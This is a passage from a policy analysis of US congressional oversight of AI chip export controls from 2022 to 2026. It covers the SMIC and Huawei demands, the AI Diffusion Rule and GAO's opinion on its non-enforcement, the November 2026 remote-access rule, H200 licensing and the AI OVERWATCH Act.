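| Update the 2022 rule and issue it in final form | BIS tightened it in October 2023 and December 2024, but through interim rules |
| Full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei | Apparently not imposed |
| Licenses for cloud computing | BIS restricted large-scale remote access in November 2026 |
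| Move companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List after 60 days | No clear evidence of consistent enforcement |

BIS met the first demand in substance. Along with the new chip limits, it added 13 entities to the Entity List: two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries. Under a version of the foreign direct product rule, foundries would need a license to send these companies the chips they had ordered, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The Republicans who wrote to Estevez in September 2023 had wanted that rule applied to SMIC.

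The next major update was BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published on December 5. It tightened the controls on chipmaking tools and extended them to more equipment made abroad. McCaul had written to BIS a month earlier to try to shape the update, which he noted in his letter the administration was already considering. The update was an interim final rule, which takes effect while BIS is still collecting comments and binds companies just as a final rule does. BIS has used this form for most of its major chip rules.

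#### SMIC and Huawei

Treasury does not appear to have placed full blocking sanctions on Huawei or SMIC. When McCaul (2024) wrote to Estevez on November 4, SMIC was on a Treasury list of Chinese military-industrial companies, which bars Americans from trading in a company's securities but does not freeze its assets. The September 2023 letter had also asked BIS to revoke all existing licenses for both companies and to bring all their subsidiaries under the Entity List. Commerce revoked some Huawei licenses in May 2024. In 2025 BIS extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies in general, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put that rule on hold in November.

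In his November 2024 letter, McCaul asked for immediate end-use checks (inspections of how a buyer uses American goods) at every SMIC plant in China, a step BIS could take without Treasury. If Beijing would not agree at once to a full audit, he wanted BIS to pause all of SMIC's licenses until officials could enter the plants and certify to Congress that SMIC was not diverting the goods.

According to McCaul, BIS applied a presumption of denial only to SMIC South, the company's most advanced production line, and placed few or no restrictions on its other plants. BIS could refuse to license a machine for SMIC South but license the same machine for a plant connected to it by a "wafer bridge", a passage for moving silicon wafers between buildings. He added that Chinese law lets the government force a company to hand over goods, whatever the terms of an American license.

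That is a good argument against setting different policies for neighboring plants. It does not prove that SMIC had broken the terms of its licenses, because SMIC could have acquired much of its equipment legally. McCaul nevertheless called SMIC South's progress a "smoking gun", reasoning that the plant could not have the American tools it needed if SMIC were following the rules. He also cited estimates that SMIC might soon make more than a million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. But one of his footnotes cites a report of a TSMC chip in a Huawei product, so SMIC may not have been Huawei's only supplier.

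Neither BIS nor the committee appears to have announced an audit of SMIC or a pause in its licenses. Since Beijing can decline inspections, the threat to pause licenses was the stronger part of McCaul's proposal.

#### Cloud computing

The October 2023 rule covered Chinese companies that bought chips abroad but not those that rented them. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in another country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this requirement in May 2026. The retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left it in doubt, according to the law-firm analysis *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

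Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican on the committee, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to bring cloud rentals under export controls. He argued that existing law covered physical exports and let China "access our tech through the cloud", according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22, as Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reported. If Lawler was right about the law, BIS could not have required licenses for cloud services when McCaul and Gallagher asked for them in 2023.

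BIS took a different approach on November 16, 2026, when it released a rule on the chips inside data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explained that a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. The threshold is a combined computing score of 12 million, equivalent to about 2,400 A100s or about 760 of their successor, the H100.

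The rule counts data centers that operate as one network together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between linked sites. It also applies when an operator acquires chips for another purpose and later transfers them for use by Chinese customers above the threshold. Operators of data centers already above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a license if they want to continue. BIS separately added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

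The new rule gave McCaul and Gallagher much of what they had asked for a little over three years earlier. They had wanted sales of cloud computing to require a license, but the rule exempts smaller rentals. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent chips from several unconnected operators that each stay below the threshold. Lawler's bill would still matter because it would write remote access into the export control law itself. Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data center deals "contestable".

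The rule's timing points to causes outside the committee. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to the scandal over the ties between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former head of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, and U.S. officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of being late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. In its announcement, BIS (2026) made the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council.

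The scandal does not fully explain the rule. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described a measure that people had been expecting for some time and that could help Commerce answer its critics. Years of letters and the House vote may have helped put the idea on the government's agenda, even if the scandal and Treasury determined when it became a rule.

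Moolenaar called it "an important step" the same day, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Three days later, Mast turned to direct sales to China by publishing the Nvidia and AMD license records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to make some of those sales.

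#### The Unverified List

The fourth demand was for BIS to enforce its 60-day policy on companies it could not check. BIS had moved at least one major company quickly, putting the memory-chip maker YMTC on the Unverified List in October 2022 and on the Entity List that December. But BIS gave as its reason the risk that YMTC would pass goods to Huawei and another listed company, so the case is weak evidence that BIS was applying the 60-day policy.

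The 27 companies that BIS removed from the Unverified List in August 2023 are also a less clear example than McCaul and Gallagher suggested. BIS removes a company after verifying that it is a legitimate recipient, so a missing check no longer justifies moving it to the Entity List, though BIS may have missed its deadline long before. The chairmen's stronger point was that several of the 27 supplied China's army. A successful check may show that a company received American goods and used them as promised, but it doesn't rule out that the company sells other products to the military.

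### From letters to the MATCH Act

The committee's later work on chipmaking tools shifted from individual companies such as SMIC to the equipment that all Chinese chipmakers buy. At a subcommittee hearing in November 2025, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, testified that the United States had kept the most advanced chips from China but not "the machines that make the machines". He was referring partly to the deep ultraviolet lithography machines that SMIC had used to make Huawei's phone chip. The United States had strict rules for its own toolmakers, while allied companies such as ASML kept selling to China. Ball called this the "worst of both worlds", according to Medill on the Hill, because American companies lost revenue and China still advanced.

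McGuire, the former official who later criticized the Nvidia approvals, told the subcommittee that 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, were exempt from the U.S. rule on foreign-made tools. He wanted to end the exemptions and restrict all equipment capable of advanced production. He thought companies would find such controls almost impossible to design around because American technology is common in the supply chain.

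Democrats at the hearing were more concerned about the administration. Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, argued that Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining tool, so other countries might see any new restriction as a return to the trade war. Julie Johnson of Texas asked about staff losses at BIS, which would have more to enforce if controls were widened. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, blamed the losses on layoffs and restructuring and said the bureau needed more technical experts and Mandarin speakers.

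On April 22, 2026, the committee approved the MATCH Act, a bill by Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican. It would require Commerce and State to review which tools the United States and its allies should keep from China, and which Chinese plants make advanced chips, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). According to the Associated Press, the related Senate proposal would compel allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions. Mast said that without these tools China "can't make their own chips". That is too strong, since SMIC already has many of the tools, but Chinese plants would find it harder to expand and replace worn parts.

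The committee approved 21 other bills that day, several of which addressed problems raised in its dispute with BIS. One would modernize the bureau's computer systems, which Estevez had blamed for slow answers to Congress. Others would station more export control officers abroad, raise civil penalties and give prosecutors and regulators ten years to bring cases. Unlike the demands in McCaul's letters, these measures would bind BIS if they became law.

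In July, lawmakers moved to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century: the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act (on tracking chips), and the AI Overwatch Act (on chip sales to China). Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the bills. Negotiators had not yet released the text of the defense bill,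 and neither chamber had voted on it.

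## The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

BIS's chip rules of 2022 and 2023 covered exports to China and other countries of concern, but buyers in most of the world could still order advanced chips without a license. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

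### How the rule worked

BIS limited the worldwide requirement with exceptions that depended on the destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) described three groups of countries.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18 countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom | Almost unrestricted, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters outside the group |
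| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | Small orders exempt, licenses and caps for larger ones |
| Restricted | China and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo | Existing controls stay in place |

BIS set the limits by adding up the chips' computing scores, the measure it had used since 2022. An H100 scores about 15,800. Under an exception for small orders, a buyer in the middle group could receive chips with a combined score of up to 26.9 million each year, or about 1,700 H100s. Larger orders needed a license and counted toward a national cap, which for most countries was 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

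Data center operators that BIS approved in advance could go well beyond the ordinary national cap. A company based in the United States or a partner country could build anywhere outside the restricted group if it met security standards. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and less than 7 percent in any other single country. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put almost 70,000 in Malaysia. Companies based in the middle group could apply for a separate status that let each install up to 320,000 advanced chips in one country through 2027. That is more than six times the ordinary national cap, so any country that wanted large-scale AI computing would have needed operators that met American security terms.

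The rule also contained the first export controls on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, so limits on chips alone would not keep the most capable models out of China. The controls covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. BIS would review license applications with a presumption of denial, but it exempted most transfers to partner countries. Open models, whose weights are published, needed no license, and neither did closed models less powerful than the best open model.

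### The arguments over the rule

BIS wanted to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries. A company in Malaysia or Singapore could order thousands of chips without a license and resell them, and in mid-2025 BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad to look for such cases. A cap on exports to a country limits how many chips buyers there can resell, even if nobody catches the smugglers.

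Later events support the concern about diversion. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026 BIS added license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, all of which had been in the middle group. But the Diffusion Rule would not have stopped every scheme, because a smuggler could have set up several companies and had each one buy up to 1,700 chips a year.

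Chip and AI executives objected to the lost sales. Shortly before the rule came out, Grant's *Commerce AI Diffusion Export Rule* quoted Ken Glueck of Oracle, who predicted that it would "shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80 percent". That figure is hard to reconcile with the published rule, which left sales within the United States and to 18 partners almost unrestricted.

The complaint that the rule offended partners has more merit. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favored group, and EU officials feared that the rule would limit access to chips. Opponents also warned that countries facing caps would buy from China instead, but China would need chips to spare, and its own AI companies were short of them. The head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

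The Select Committee on China took a middle position in a January 6 letter, a week before BIS issued the rule. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi supported export controls in principle but complained that BIS had developed this one "without industry input". They wanted to use foreign demand for American AI to draw countries and companies away from Beijing.

### The withdrawal and the June 2025 hearing

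On May 13, 2025, Commerce called the Diffusion Rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", told its enforcement staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement. Exporters had not yet had to apply for the new licenses, so the announcement changed little in practice. The older limits on sales to China stayed in force.

A month later, on June 12, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, testified before the Foreign Affairs Committee's South and Central Asia Subcommittee. Its chairman, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, focused on smuggling and enforcement. In his opening remarks, he praised a budget request that would raise enforcement funding by 133 percent, quoted DeepSeek's chief executive to show that American controls were working, and did not mention the Diffusion Rule (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement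 at Hearing*, 2025).

Kessler was asking for $303 million, which he said would pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents in the United States and raise the number of export control officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios. The withdrawal made this request more important because, without caps on the middle group, BIS had to find diverted chips one case at a time, and even 30 officers would have had most of the world to cover.

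Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, supported the larger budget but said export controls alone would not win the AI race. "We can't just slow China down," she said. She pointed out that the administration also wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's chip research by 54 percent and its budget for bringing new chips to market by 28 percent.

On July 17, Mark Alford of Missouri and seven other House Republicans, none of whom appears to have been on the Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Alford (2025), they praised him for dropping the rule and asked him to replace it quickly, without the "tiers and caps that confused close allies and partners". They proposed customer checks and security controls for technology designed to train the most advanced models, and free trade in the rest.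 These categories would be hard to separate, because companies use chips such as the H100 both to train models and to run them.

### Export controls as bargaining chips

The committee's Democrats were more troubled by the administration's handling of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just under the 2023 limits. The administration restricted the chip in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then described the restriction as a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with Beijing.

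Meeks and Krishnamoorthi protested to Lutnick in a July 28 letter, summarized in the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration* (2025). They wrote that the two secretaries had contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony, probably given at the June hearing. They also cited a New York Times report that Trump had changed course in a meeting with Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, without consulting the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy. They argued that adversaries would conclude that the right corporate leader could get the President to drop a national security policy.

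The administration has a possible legal answer, since the Export Control Reform Act allows controls for foreign policy as well as national security. The letter's practical argument is harder to answer. The United States wants allies to give up sales to China for the sake of security, and allies have less reason to do so if the United States might bargain away its own controls.

### A rule on the books that nobody enforces

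Commerce had announced the end of the Diffusion Rule in a press release without changing the regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act requires an agency to send each new rule to both chambers and the head of GAO before it takes effect. It then gives Congress 60 days to use special procedures to overturn the rule.

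GAO answered on May 12, 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, treating the planned repeal and the refusal to enforce as separate actions. Commerce had taken none of the formal steps needed to repeal the Diffusion Rule, so the rule remained legally in effect and GAO had no final repeal to review. But GAO concluded that the order to stop enforcing it was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress, because the order was final, applied to every exporter and set policy for the future.

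Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited two earlier GAO decisions, one on prosecuting people who crossed the border illegally and one on ending a program that returned migrants to Mexico. GAO replied that those policies had left people's legal rights and duties unchanged, whereas Commerce had set aside the licensing system for a whole industry. It also quoted Commerce's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", an effect that a purely internal instruction would not have had.

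GAO's 2024 decision on student loans was harder to distinguish. It found that the Education Department did not have to send Congress a policy that temporarily suspended penalties for missed payments. Like Commerce's policy on the Diffusion Rule, the loan policy left a legal duty in place but suspended its enforcement. GAO distinguished the loan policy because payments remained due, interest kept accruing and penalties would return after twelve months. Commerce had set no date for resuming enforcement and was acting as if the Diffusion Rule were already gone.

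GAO's opinion did not compel Commerce to enforce the rule. Congress could pass a resolution overturning the non-enforcement policy, but Trump could veto it, and House Republicans had little reason to revive a Biden rule that several of them had denounced. The unrepealed text is a bigger problem for exporters, who have to rely on a press release when they ship without a license that the regulations require.

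The rule was still in the federal regulations when GAO checked in April 2026. BIS has since addressed some of the same problems with narrower measures. In November 2026, it added license requirements for five countries that the worldwide requirement would already have covered, which suggests that BIS did not consider the worldwide requirement to be in effect.

### The committee and the H200

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. BIS published the conditions on January 13, 2026. An applicant had to show that the sale would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips.

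The committee held a hearing on AI competition with China the next day. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, Mast warned that China would likely overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. But he defended the new policy when Democrats attacked it, pointing out that it ruled out military users and controlled remote access. Huizenga also welcomed the rule, but said rules are "only as good as your willingness to enforce them". McCaul had made much the same point about the first chip rule in 2022.

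Meeks called the policy a strategic mistake and doubted that the administration would choose the right customers. Jim Costa, a California Democrat, said the ban on military use "rings hollow" because of China's military-civil fusion strategy. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, testified that the ban would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". The license records that Mast released in November 2026 support these doubts, since they show that BIS had approved sales to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

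Some Republicans argued that H200 sales would keep China dependent on a second-tier American chip. Beijing seemed to see that dependence as a risk. Reuters reported on the day of the hearing that Chinese customs authorities were telling agents the chips were not permitted, and that officials had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary.

#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

A week after the hearing, the committee voted 42 to 2 for Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a role in chip exports like the one it has in foreign arms sales. The bill sets two thresholds of computing power. Exporting chips above the lower threshold, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to China and other countries of concern would require a license, which Congress could block by joint resolution. The bill would ban exports to those countries of chips above the higher threshold, such as Nvidia's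 newer Blackwell line, for at least two years.

White House AI adviser David Sacks opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying that it "handicaps" Trump's ability to position the country against China. Mast replied publicly that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales to China, but that he himself was advising Trump against them. The administration may have been divided, however. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, Mast said he based his final text partly on technical assistance from the administration.

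Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, both Republicans, voted no and did not explain why at the meeting. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted present. He said "Congress is not a good regulator" and wanted lawmakers to review sales at the start of the licensing process so that their review would not hold up production. Meeks voted for the bill but would have preferred to ban H200 sales outright. In December he had introduced a bill to do that, but the committee had not taken it up. Republicans rejected a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endanger national security.

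The wide margin therefore reflects agreement on a compromise. The bill would temporarily write the existing ban on Blackwell sales into law but let H200 sales continue under review. Congress would find it hard to stop a particular sale, because the President can veto a joint resolution and his Commerce Department would have approved the license. The bill would probably mainly delay sales and give Congress more information.

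Mast tried to attach chip-license requirements to the House defense bill in June 2026. On July 14 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, announced that his version of the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the Senate's defense bill. His version shortened the ban on the most advanced chips to 18 months. Before licensing weaker chips, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, break existing controls or let unauthorized users reach the chips remotely. Banks's list of the main provisions, published in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), does not include a power for Congress to block individual licenses. If the final text omits that power, the bill will resemble the arms-sales process much less. In early December both chambers had yet to vote on the final defense bill.

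### Kessler and the committee in 2026

Kessler testified before the committee again on July 14, the day of Banks's announcement. He called his enforcement unit "overburdened" and asked for an increase of $215 million, to $450 million, which would let him hire more than 300 enforcement officers. The current budget would therefore be about $235 million, well below the $303 million he had requested a year earlier.

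BIS had by then approved about $10 billion in H200 licenses, though few of the chips had shipped. Huizenga pressed him on May 31 guidance that seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Meeks questioned the use of export controls in trade talks. Members of both parties also complained that BIS had added no companies to the Entity List for eight months, according to Legis1 (2026). During that time, the administration had suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies under a trade agreement with Beijing. If the administration was also holding back listings to protect the agreement, a larger enforcement staff would not have solved the lack of new listings.

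In late 2026 the committee turned its attention to Nvidia again because of the scandal over Huang's ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Mast and Moolenaar questioned Huang under oath on December 1 and published the transcript three days later (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

Mast, who had defended the H200 policy in January, now directed his strongest criticism at Kessler. On December 3 he accused Kessler of helping Nvidia get around export controls and failing to act on suspected smuggling. "I think he's the one that's guilty in all of this," Mast said, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026). Commerce disputed the allegations, saying that export control penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 and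 that authorities had charged more than 300 people and five corporations. Those totals are evidence of tougher enforcement in general, but they do not resolve the complaint about Nvidia.

Bessent's account supports the charge of delay. He said in November that Treasury, State and Defense had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). This does not prove that Kessler was helping Nvidia evade the rules, and the long pause in Entity List additions may have resulted more from the administration's trade policy than from his own decisions.
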